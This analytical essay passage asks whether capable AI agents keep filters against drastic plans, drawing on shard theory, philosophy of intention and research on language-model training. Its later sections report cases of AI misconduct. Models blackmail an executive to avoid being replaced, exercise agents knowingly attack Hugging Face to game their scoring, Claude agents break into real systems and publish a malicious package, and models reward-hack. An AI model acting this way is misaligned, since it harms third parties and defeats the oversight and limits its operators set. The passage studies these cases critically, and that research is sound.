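The case for stability starts from shard theory, an account of how people acquire values that Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile is rewarding, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke. After many such events, the person has a "friendship shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like those that formed it. On this theory, a person's values are a collection of such shards.

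A shard affects which plans a person thinks of, including plans about what to think about next, rather than only grading finished plans. Turner later illustrated the consequences with a story about a mother who wants her son to work hard. If she makes him care about her evaluation of his work, a clever son will look for ways to fool her, but if she makes him care about working hard, he has no reason to do so and some reason to avoid it. Turner expects a reflective AI that wants diamonds to behave like the son who cares about working hard. It may know that some plan would trick it into seeing diamonds where there are none, but it won't search for that plan because it can predict that searching would lead to fewer diamonds.

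Turner sketches a planner that starts with an empty plan, generates five possible changes, adopts one that it predicts will produce more diamonds, and repeats until it can't find an improvement. It never ranks all possible plans, so it is much less exposed to the optimizer's curse.

This explains well why an agent would protect the values that steer it, but not why it would protect a railway. Turner's planner would melt one if the steel helped it make diamonds. The railway is safe only if concern for it is one of the shards that steer the agent. If the agent merely has a habit of not thinking about railways, its diamond shard gives it a strong reason to drop the habit once it notices it.

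Turner's own examples include an otherwise kind man who becomes abusive whenever he stays at a particular holiday home. When he isn't there, he knows this about himself, so he avoids the place and tries to get rid of the tendency. So reflective agents made of shards do revise themselves, and they remove whatever the rest of their values oppose. A paperclip agent whose other concerns all involve paperclips would likewise try to get rid of its railway filter.

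The alignment researcher Rohin Shah raised a further problem in reply to Turner. Considering only two or three plans doesn't by itself make an agent safer, because its safety depends on how it came up with those plans. An agent that protects its values will also protect bad ones. If trainers accidentally rewarded an AI for producing pictures of diamonds, it would guard its attachment to pictures as carefully as another AI would guard its attachment to real diamonds.

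Shard theory may also describe values as more context-specific than they are. ErisApprentice objects in *Shard Theory* (2024) that the theory resembles conditioning, in which an animal learns a response to a particular situation, and leaves out top-down influences that may make human value learning less tied to context. For example, a person who reads an argument against cruelty can apply it the same day to animals they have never met. An agent that learns this way could extend its concern for passengers, or equally its instruction to make paperclips, to every plan it makes, including plans to change itself.

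### Practices with their own standards

Peli Grietzer's essay in The Gradient defends a stronger kind of stability than shard theory does. It is about practices whose standards cover means as well as ends, and its main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao, who observed that good mathematics tends to lead to more good mathematics. A mathematician therefore promotes the subject by doing it well. Grietzer's formula is "promote x x-ingly", so someone devoted to kindness promotes it by kind means.

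This way of acting works only under what Grietzer calls the material efficacy condition, which requires that doing the thing well now also be roughly the best way, among actions of that sort, to bring about more of it later. When the condition holds, success keeps strengthening the practice. A goal separate from its means lacks this protection. Grietzer imagines a government that tries to spread democracy through a secret police force and raises its budget whenever the police report finding an enemy of democracy. The police may grow until they distort the goal they were meant to serve.

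The essay includes a decision rule for virtues such as honesty. The agent adds a score for how honest its present action is to a score for how much honesty it can expect from itself in the future. Both scores have upper limits, for example 10 for the present and 4 for the future.

| Action | Honesty now (up to 10) | Future honesty (up to 4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the whole truth | 9 | 1 | 10 |
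| Leave out one detail, and keep a job that rewards honesty | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Commit a huge fraud to fund a school of honesty | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The agent leaves out the detail but refuses to commit the fraud, however large the school is. Unlike a lasting prior, this rule gives the fourth premise a limit that even an enormous reward wouldn't override.

Grietzer then asks whether an AI devoted to mathematics would refrain from seizing the planet for computing power, and thinks the prospects are "good, but not simple". The AI would care about influencing the future only through excellent mathematical work, but it is hard to decide what counts as doing mathematics. Picking up a pen seems to count. It is less clear whether a mathematician is doing mathematics while taking the bus to the office or buying amphetamines, or whether an AI is doing it when it opens a programming tool or harvests the Earth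 for computers.

No practice can supply all its own resources, so Grietzer adds "support practices", such as constructing offices for mathematicians or counselling couples. The limits on these practices mostly concern the people being supported. An AI marriage therapist on Mars might treat its clients with perfect tact and still strip the Earth for computing power to treat them better. Grietzer answers that every practice must also be carried out kindly, respectfully and honestly. The protection then comes mostly from a general concern for others, with little contribution from the boundaries of mathematics.

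A further difficulty arises when keeping the filter would greatly set back the agent's goal. Excellent mathematics is the best way to promote mathematics *among mathematical actions*, but Grietzer says it needn't be the best among all actions. In one of the essay's examples, a billionaire offers 100 billion dollars to mathematical research if a leading mathematician will do some long division by hand. The efficacy condition holds in ordinary circumstances, and a plan that would serve the goal 250 times better than any ordinary plan falls outside them. Grietzer also allows that the argument may not deter a "god-like optimizer" able to simulate whole civilizations, but maintains that for any lesser agent, an excellent contribution is the best way to act on its hopes for a practice.

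### Not weighing an option

Philosophers have described several ways a person can exclude an option without weighing it. The most practical comes from Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Someone who intends to spend Tuesday in Leeds doesn't weigh spending it in Paris, because the intention screens out incompatible options. In 1988, Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack turned this idea into a design for artificial agents with limited time. One mechanism removes options that conflict with the agent's existing plans. Another, the override, quickly checks options for signs of a serious problem or an exceptional opportunity and lets those through for fuller consideration.

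How sensitive the override should be depends on how much time and effort reconsidering takes. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested this in 1991 with simulated agents that collected points on a changing grid. Broadly, agents that stuck to a plan until it was finished did better when the grid changed slowly, and agents that kept reconsidering did better when it changed fast. A single-minded maximizer would keep a filter of this kind, since the override exists to catch the plans that would be too great a loss if the filter hid them.

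John McDowell's *Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?* (1978) contrasts a virtuous person with one who merely has self-control. The self-controlled person sees the profit in a theft as a reason to steal but finds the reasons against it stronger. For the virtuous person, the wrongness of the theft silences the profit, so that in this situation the profit isn't a reason at all. A maximizer would not accept this silencing. The virtuous person can still notice the profit, and may know exactly how much money is in the safe and how pleasant it would be to have it. Bernard Williams came closer to describing a limit on noticing in 1973, when he wrote of people who find certain acts unthinkable and would regard it as dishonourable even to entertain them as options.

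The railway plan shows how these differ. In the table, one agent has never thought of the plan. Another screens it out because it has arranged to ship its paperclips by rail next week, but any gain above a billion paperclips would trigger its override. A third weighs the plan and counts the harm to passengers as a loss of 100 million paperclips. For the fourth, the harm silences the gain, so the extra paperclips give it no reason to carry out the plan.

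| Agent | Nobody mentions the plan | An employee shows that it yields 5 million | The yield turns out to be 5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has never thought of it | Adds a night shift | Melts the track | Melts the track |
| Screens it out, with an override | Adds a night shift | Adds a night shift | Melts the track |
| Weighs it against the harm | Adds a night shift | Adds a night shift | Melts the track |
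| Silences the gain | Adds a night shift | Adds a night shift | Adds a night shift |

The agents behave alike until somebody speaks up. The agent with the override and the agent that weighs the harm continue to behave alike until the shipment has gone. The plan then no longer conflicts with anything the agent with the override intends, so that agent will melt the track for 5 million.

Only an agent that silences the gain, giving it no weight at all, will keep its filter however large the gain becomes. However, McDowell was describing what virtue is like, and didn't argue that every effective agent must have it. An embezzler who weighs each theft coolly may be very good at running a company. Some philosophers also doubt that virtue silences as much as McDowell claims. Aristotle, whom McDowell was interpreting, wrote that a brave man faces death with more pain than others because his life is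 more worth living, which suggests that the loss still carries some weight for him.

### What a lasting filter would need

A capable agent will keep a filter only if reconsidering it has some disadvantage. Reconsidering takes time and risks error, but both problems shrink as an agent becomes faster and better informed. Damage to its reputation may be a more lasting deterrent. A railway company would offer cheaper freight to a factory that it could trust never to look for ways to melt the track, so even an agent that wants only paperclips might choose to keep its filter. This incentive works as long as outsiders can tell whether the agent has the filter. If they can't, the agent does better by removing it and pretending to have kept it.

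The values in the filter also have to apply when the agent revises itself, and an ordinary option prior may not ensure this. Such a prior might give "melt the railway" a probability of one in a million because people hardly ever do that, but give "improve the planning software" a high probability because engineers do that every day. The agent could then delete the filter during a routine upgrade without ever considering railways. To prevent this, the agent would have to check how each upgrade would affect the passengers, which requires caring about them and not just avoiding a type of plan.

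Outside pressure can remove a filter that the agent would have kept. Suppose a company runs 100 copies of its agent, one of which has lost the filter and makes 10% more paperclips than the others. If the company reallocates its copies every week in proportion to their output, the version without the filter will make up half of them after about 48 weeks, without any copy having to decide anything. Grietzer expects practices to withstand this sort of selection because good work strengthens the practice that produced it, but that holds only while the practice is competitive. A filter that hides a much better plan is, by definition, at a disadvantage wherever someone rewards paperclips alone. It would last only if the company, its customers or the law also penalized the damage.

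The best reply for those who expect the agent to revise its filter is that the filter has to survive every review, because an agent that has dropped it and wants only paperclips has no reason to put it back. Even if the chance of losing the filter were 1% a year, the agent would have about a 63% chance of losing it within a century.

The best reply in defense of stability uses Häggström's point that a maximizer judges any new goal by its present one. An agent that cares about both paperclips and passengers would likewise judge it seriously bad to lose its concern for passengers. If reflection makes a single goal stable, it should make several goals stable too, at least when the agent can trade them off without contradiction. Such an agent can be consistent without becoming single-minded, and a more capable version of it would probably be better at protecting both concerns.

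That reply works for values the agent already holds and uses when deciding whether to change itself, but not for a filter that only makes certain plans unlikely to come to mind. A capable agent with one goal would discard such a filter once it learned that the filter hindered its goal. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for agents that start out caring about several things, but the need to filter options doesn't ensure that an agent will start out that way.

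## How training shapes what language models propose

Language models are a good test of whether capable agents start out caring about several things, because they learn from people what is worth considering. Developers train them first on enormous amounts of human writing, then on feedback and problems with checkable answers. Each stage changes which plans a model is likely to propose.

### From human text to an option prior

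A language model writes one word-piece at a time. It calculates a probability for every word-piece in its vocabulary, given the text so far. A program picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next word-piece in human text, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model to make the correct one more probable. Developers call the result a base model. A base model asked by a paperclip company for sources of steel will tend to list what people usually list, such as suppliers and scrap dealers. The model's predictions about text therefore also work as an option prior.

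In the second stage, people compare pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning makes the kind they prefer more likely. People don't only prefer good conduct. The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique* describes an analysis of 6,874 pairs of answers in which raters tended to prefer the more typical one. Models that learn from such ratings become repetitive and may tell the same joke every time. But when researchers asked for five jokes with a probability for each, they got five different ones, so the training had not erased the less typical jokes.

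The third stage uses problems that a program can check, such as maths questions with known answers or code that must pass tests. The model typically receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. This score doesn't depend on whether a considerate person would have taken the same steps.

### Heylighen's predictions

Heylighen expects language models to favour morally acceptable actions, largely because they learn to predict human text and authors usually write what their readers will accept. A model might complete "Killing innocent people is" with "evil", but almost certainly not with "a type of motor sport". He then imagines asking a model to design a system that maximizes paperclip production. He argues that even a model that could work out how to turn living tissue into paperclips would never suggest feeding people into the factory, because the probability of generating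 that idea "is zero". The one possible exception he mentions is a model trained on commentaries about Bostrom's thought experiment.

He also predicts that a language model can't separate knowledge from values, because it uses both at once to select each step. In his view, the orthogonality thesis therefore doesn't apply to such a model.

The exception could cover almost any model trained on the web, where people have discussed the paperclip story for years. Human writing also contains crime novels, trial reports and military history, and a model needs to anticipate a villain's next move to predict such texts well.

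Rare plans also remain possible, because the standard calculation gives every word-piece a probability above zero. Suppose a model includes the railway in one of every 10,000 lists of steel sources. A company that requests 100 lists a day has about a 97% chance of seeing the railway at least once within a year. Developers can prevent this by discarding unlikely word-pieces before the program chooses one. A common setting keeps only the most likely word-pieces that together make up 95% of the probability. But probabilities depend on the text so far, so "railway" may pass the same filter once an employee has mentioned the track.

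The model's own earlier steps are also part of that text. It might reason that scrap is the cheapest steel, that disused track is scrap, that a line with two trains a week is nearly disused, and that nobody would miss it. If each of these four steps has a one-in-five chance given the steps before it, the model will follow the whole chain about once in 625 attempts, even if it would almost never propose the final step at the start.

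Heylighen similarly acknowledges that a model trying to save a user's job might look for incriminating facts about the user's boss and turn to blackmail. He would prevent this with guardrails, or further training to reject unethical actions, though he accepts that users can sometimes get around them. If a model needs guardrails against blackmail, its sense of what is plausible isn't enough to exclude harmful steps.

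Completing a sentence about killing shows that a model can predict what people say about killing, but it doesn't show that the model would avoid killing. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) found that language models predicted everyday social norms better than nearly all individual people. That ability could help a model break norms unnoticed as well as follow them.

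### The typical and the ideal in models

*A Theory of LLM Sampling* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models mix the typical with the ideal, as people did in the experiment on flubbing. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a list of how many hours 100 people had spent on an invented hobby called "glubbing", with a grade for each amount. The average was about 45 hours. They varied which amounts got the best grades, then asked the model either for the average or for a sample number of hours. They repeated each version 100 times.

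| Amounts with the best grades | Average the model reported | Mean of the numbers it picked |
|---|---|---|
| Long hours | 44.9 | 46.7 |
| Hours near the average | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| Short hours | 45.0 | 36.5 |

The picks moved towards the better grades even though nobody had asked for a good number. Instructions to avoid the bias did not remove it. The researchers then asked about 500 real quantities. In the 444 usable cases, GPT-4's sample was on the ideal side of its own average 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

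They also compared several base models with versions further trained to follow instructions. The table shows how often the samples were on the ideal side.

| Model | Base model | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 54% | 61% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 61% | 64% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 62% | 69% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 61% | 72% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 73% | 78% |

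All but the smallest base model differed clearly from chance. The pull towards the ideal therefore seems to start with human text and grow with later training. This supports the third premise of the argument from relevance, because the option prior contains a preference that was not in the request.

Such a preference isn't necessarily a safeguard. When Sivaprasad and colleagues asked GPT-4 to act as a doctor and estimate recovery times for 35 sets of symptoms, 26 of its estimates leaned towards the ideal recovery time. The ideal was usually shorter than the average, so a hospital that relied on these estimates might send patients home too early.

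The glubbing results also count against Heylighen's second prediction. Changing a line of grades in the prompt was enough to change which numbers the model picked, but its estimate of the average stayed at 45. The model could evidently distinguish what was typical from what was good.

Sivaprasad and colleagues conclude that models' ideals need not match people's, partly because the shifts in models' and people's answers had a correlation of −0.02. But this figure compares how far each group's answers moved towards its own ideal, so it is weak evidence about whether the ideals match. The experiments also asked for single numbers without step-by-step reasoning, a very different task from planning a factory.

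### Whether reinforcement learning adds new solutions

If training on checkable problems only changes how often a model proposes solutions it could already produce, human text would still limit what it can propose. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures how reliable a single attempt is, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring everything the model can solve.

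The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves problems A and B in 5% of attempts each, and training raises its success rate on A to 90% but lowers its success rate on B to zero.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 5% | 5% | nearly 100% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them when each model had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. In a separate experiment, pass@1 on the training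 problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 fell.

With so many attempts, a model may reach the right final answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on 25 school maths problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems.

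Later results mostly agree. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B, a newer model, by 2.1 percentage points, while its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), training raised both pass@1 and pass@256, but a teacher guided the model on problems near or beyond its limits, so the new solutions may have come from the teacher. Yue and colleagues had already found that a model could extend its range by learning from a stronger model's written solutions.

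Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a small model whose pass@1 on 120 competition problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% after reinforcement learning. To find which word choices were responsible, they let the base model write the solutions but used the trained model's preferred word-piece wherever the two models' first choices differed. This replaced only about 4% of the word-pieces and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of it by itself.

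Strengthening the base model's existing preferences did not produce a comparable gain on these problems, so training had also changed a few decisions that redirected the rest of the answer. The mixture of the two models also kept more variety than the trained model, solving 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4%.

All these experiments used fairly small models, so they can't settle what much longer training does to larger ones. Heylighen himself notes that AI has had impressive results in proving and disproving mathematical conjectures. So a prior learned from human text evidently doesn't confine a system to solutions people have already written down, even if most of the steps are familiar.

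Whether training adds solutions or only reweights them matters less to the argument from relevance than it may seem. A model that proposes melting the railway once in 10,000 attempts can already produce that plan. Training that raises the rate to nine attempts in ten adds no new solution, but it greatly changes how the company's agent behaves.

### What a penalty for leaving the base model can miss

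Developers can try to keep drastic plans rare by adding a KL penalty for departing from the base model, though a big enough reward can outweigh it. Another weakness is that the base model only imitates the people whose behaviour the developer trusts (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*).

Suppose those people would never melt a railway. A perfect imitator would give the plan a probability of zero, so the penalty for choosing it would be infinite. But a limited number of examples can't settle how people would act in an unfamiliar situation, so an imitator trained on them may give the plan a small probability. If that probability is one in 1,000, an agent that always chooses the plan incurs a penalty of only log 1,000, or about 6.9.

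The agent may incur this penalty only once. After it starts to behave strangely, the imitator assigns a high probability to more strange behaviour, so each further step adds little to the penalty. Cohen and colleagues proved a version of this for an idealized imitator that gives some weight to every computable pattern and more weight to simple ones. Whenever something simple but unprecedented happens, some policy can earn close to the maximum reward for a limited total penalty, however long the agent acts. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and that happens extremely slowly.

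They then ran a small experiment with the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher talking to a student and earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. They limited the agent's KL divergence from the base model over the whole conversation to either 10 or 20.

With a limit of 20, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student fell silent too. The first few empty replies used much of the agent's allowance, but later ones used almost none. With a limit of 10, the agent fell silent only some of the time. Another language model judged the original teacher better in 89% of comparisons with the limit-20 agent and 85% with the limit-10 agent.

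A divergence of 10 lets an agent always do something that the base model does only once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubted that real teachers respond to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence even that often, which suggests that the base model made this strange behaviour more likely than it is among people. But the experiment tested only part of the theory, because silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its reward.

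As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator that considers several plausible models of the trusted person, gives each action the lowest probability any of them gives it, and asks for help when the models disagree. If one of the models is accurate, an action the person would never take gets a probability of zero. The researchers did not know how to build a practical version.

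Later work has found that KL penalties help but often limit useful learning. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) studied reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in its scoring instead of doing the task. Before reinforcement learning, the model's measured rate of reward hacking was 0.0% under every prompt. Training without a penalty raised it to 49.8% when the prompt cast the model as a programmer. A strong KL penalty suppressed the hacking but kept the model's accuracy within 3 points of its level before reinforcement learning. Penalizing outputs that the original model would rarely produce in its default persona reduced the hacking and kept the improvement in accuracy.

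The rise from 0.0% shows that a behaviour that never appears in tests may still be possible. The better penalty held back the exploit but not the skill, which also suggests that a lasting prior can be selective.

Other researchers have tried to make the reward harder to exploit. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) steers training towards regions where small changes to the model's weights make little difference to the reward, because the reward tends to be more accurate there. This worked better than a KL penalty in several experiments, including one in which a model could otherwise learn to fool an AI judge. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reported less encouraging results. In simple grid worlds with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safety, training on the reward did not improve safety and sometimes reduced it.

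Some developers leave out the KL penalty when training on checkable problems. Yue and colleagues, following two earlier projects, did so when comparing training methods, to avoid limiting what the model could learn. When they added a small penalty, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower, so the penalty did not preserve the base model's range of solutions. Without a KL penalty, nothing in the training objective preserves the original prior, so it survives only where the rewards don't favor changing it.

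### Values that change while competence remains

Training can also change a model's values far outside the task it practises. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Training on much the same code did not have this effect when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

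Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that emergent misalignment is broad but uneven, with some questions producing much worse answers than others. A model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training partly predicted how well aligned its answer would be afterwards, so the damage seems to depend partly on tendencies the model already had. The researchers also varied the learning schedule for one narrow task, but found no strong example of a model that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned in general.

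Emergent misalignment supports Heylighen's view that a model's values are not held in a separate part of the model. Training on one kind of bad behaviour can affect many others, presumably because human writing associates them. But the models could still write code and answer questions fluently after their values had changed, so the connections among a model's values don't ensure that it will lose its abilities if it loses its good values.

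Heylighen could answer that these models still have many values, some of them now bad, and that his main prediction concerns a model forced to pursue one measure of success. He expected such a model to exploit loopholes, lose flexibility and succumb to the frame problem. Reward hacking confirms the first prediction, and the fall in pass@k at large k gives some support to the second. The evidence counts against the third, because reinforcement learning on a single score made models more reliable at finding solutions, even though there were as many possible texts as before.

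This is probably because training on a single score starts with a base model that has already learned which steps are worth trying. Reinforcement learning keeps most of that knowledge but changes what the model uses it for. For example, a model can learn from human text that scrap yards sell steel and that railway tracks contain it. Later training can make the model less reluctant to take the track without making it forget either fact.

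A language model can therefore keep its learned sense of relevance and much of its competence after training changes the values in its prior, although developers can't yet change those values precisely. The evidence is strongest for tasks with a clear score. None of these experiments left a model with only one concern and then had it run something as open-ended as a factory, so they don't show that a single-minded model would cope there.

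## How single-mindedly AI agents have acted

In the summer of 2026, AI agents taking routine cybersecurity tests broke into outside organisations' computer systems. Investigations of these break-ins provide the best evidence so far of what capable agents do when a drastic plan looks useful and nothing external stops them.

An agent pursues a task single-mindedly if no other concern changes what it does until the task is over. It may know that a plan breaks a rule or harms someone, but it gives up the plan only when the plan stops looking useful. A stable final goal also carries over from one task to the next. An agent could single-mindedly pursue a spreadsheet task one day and a newsletter task the next without having a goal that spans both. A paperclip maximizer would want paperclips on both days, and would neglect the newsletter if that let it make more of them. Investigators can detect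 single-minded pursuit of a task by looking at what makes an agent stop, but to detect a final goal they have to compare its conduct across many tasks.

### Tests with conflicting goals

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers as assistants with access to a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model had a goal that the company was abandoning. It read that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In 96% of runs, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. Many models wrote that blackmail was wrong and then blackmailed the executive anyway.

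The scenario made the means of blackmail obvious and left few alternatives, so the results are better evidence of what the models would choose than of what they would think of by themselves. The models may also have suspected a test. When Anthropic asked Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, the model blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. By contrast, in two of the four incidents that Anthropic investigated in 2026, the models attacked real systems while writing that their surroundings were simulated.

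### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a cybersecurity exercise. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string of text. The main outside account of what happened next is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

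The exercise's designers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken in the specified way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave messages for one another even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents were copies of a research model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as a prototype not intended for release. Nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

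Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct strings. But they believed the record of their work would also be checked, and that any agent that hadn't used the specified weakness would fail. They hoped to find information at Hugging Face about how the scoring worked. METR used an AI model to label the reasons of 100 agents that joined in during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent.

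| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scoring program or reach it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Reset the practice program | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

METR didn't have time to check these labels in detail, but most of the reasons clearly lead back to the exercise. Agents also recognized that the attack was unauthorized. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. In about 1,300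 transcripts, METR found three to six agents that considered reporting misconduct to a human, and none that tried to.

Some concerns did hold a few agents back. One agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's machines but decided not to, though it carried on with the rest of the attack. A third asked the others whether it could email a researcher to request a private dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security), and the third agent obeyed. The vetoing agent appears to be the one that had found the login details used to begin the attack. Its learned reluctance evidently covered deceiving a person but not breaking into a company's computers.

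The agents weren't single-minded about their own scores either. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances but might teach the others something. One volunteer had plenty of its budget left but thought it had already spoiled its attempt. It wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent cancelled a similar experiment because it would have risked failing its own task. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to cooperate in certain cases, which may explain some of this behavior. Whatever the cause, concern for the other agents made the drastic plan more attractive and didn't moderate the agents' concern for their own scores.

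METR's account has serious limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and couldn't question the research model. To read the transcripts, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, and they warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The agreed scope didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reported that METR had already urged companies to investigate the motives behind such incidents and the origins of those motives.

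### Claude models on the real internet

Anthropic examined four of its own incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In each, a Claude model was working alone on an exercise much like OpenAI's. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet, where it broke into systems unrelated to the exercise.

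Anthropic published its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, in July 2026. At the time, it thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. By September it had found two deeper problems: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm for the sake of the task.

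The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which spent most of its run trying to publish a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's live database. Throughout the run, it described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. Researchers later showed each piece of evidence by itself to separate copies of the model, which classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly identified only 1% as real.

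So the model could recognise the evidence but gave it almost no weight during the run. This was a relevance judgment that worked in the opposite direction from the one Heylighen describes. It protected the task from a competing concern, much as attention kept people filling a net they should have abandoned.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the runs with small changes to see what would make the models stop. This is like telling the paperclip agent something new about the railway and seeing whether it changes its plan. The table shows how often each model still acted against the outside target.

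| Model | What the researchers added | Continued without it | Continued with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Technical signs that the network was real | about 45% | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the machine was on the public internet | about 45% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the business was years old | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 69% | 23% |
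| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note forbidding access | 69% | 0% |
| Internal research model | A sentence in its own reasoning that the target was real | 94.5% | 0% |

With the technical signs, Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but its actions didn't change. After the plain statement, it gave up its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Opus 4.7 had correctly treated its target as a real company all along, but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. After seeing the notice, it still acted, but mostly to read pages and data.

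In its original run, the research model stopped attacking after it recognised the name of a real company. This was lucky, since it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from the same point. If each further ten actions carried the same independent chance of stopping, the model would need about 120 actions to reach a 50% chance of having stopped. Anthropic points out that the decisions may not be independent, in which case the model could have continued indefinitely.

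Two other findings count against the idea that these models wanted the secret string above everything else. Researchers replayed the research model's task from the point where its target went offline and told the model that it could end a failed task without penalty. It ended the task in every replay. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible and tried eight times to give up, but a second configuration error kept the command for giving up from working. The model then broke into a stranger's machine. An agent that cared only about the string would have had no reason to quit, though one that cared about its score might have quit once it knew there was no penalty.

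### Why the filters gave way

One explanation is that the models' learned filters never excluded such plans. A filter based on what is plausible in context can't do much to exclude hacking when the exercise asks for it. At Hugging Face, messages from other agents also added the attack to the options considered by every agent that read them.

An agent's own recent steps can have a similar effect. Anthropic inserted a reminder of the task's limits into replays of the Mythos 5 run. The model stopped in 90% of them when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Without a reminder, it never stopped. A reminder could prompt the model's concern for staying within limits, but that concern faded within a few turns. The reminder may also have changed what the model took its task to be, so stopping doesn't prove that it was concerned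 for the people affected.

A second explanation is that training reshaped the filter by rewarding models for finishing tasks, however they did it. The best evidence comes from a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of the eight production models Anthropic tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in how it was scored did so in 38% of runs.

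Training can also make a model less single-minded. Anthropic now says it was a mistake to leave early versions of some exercises out of Mythos 5's training, including ones that rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, while a version trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8.

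Later models also did better in a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going out of bounds. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the situation was simulated.

However, Anthropic found no single cause in its training data, and biased reasoning did not become more common as reinforcement learning went on. Flawed training tasks seem to make models more reckless, but this evidence doesn't show that all task training does.

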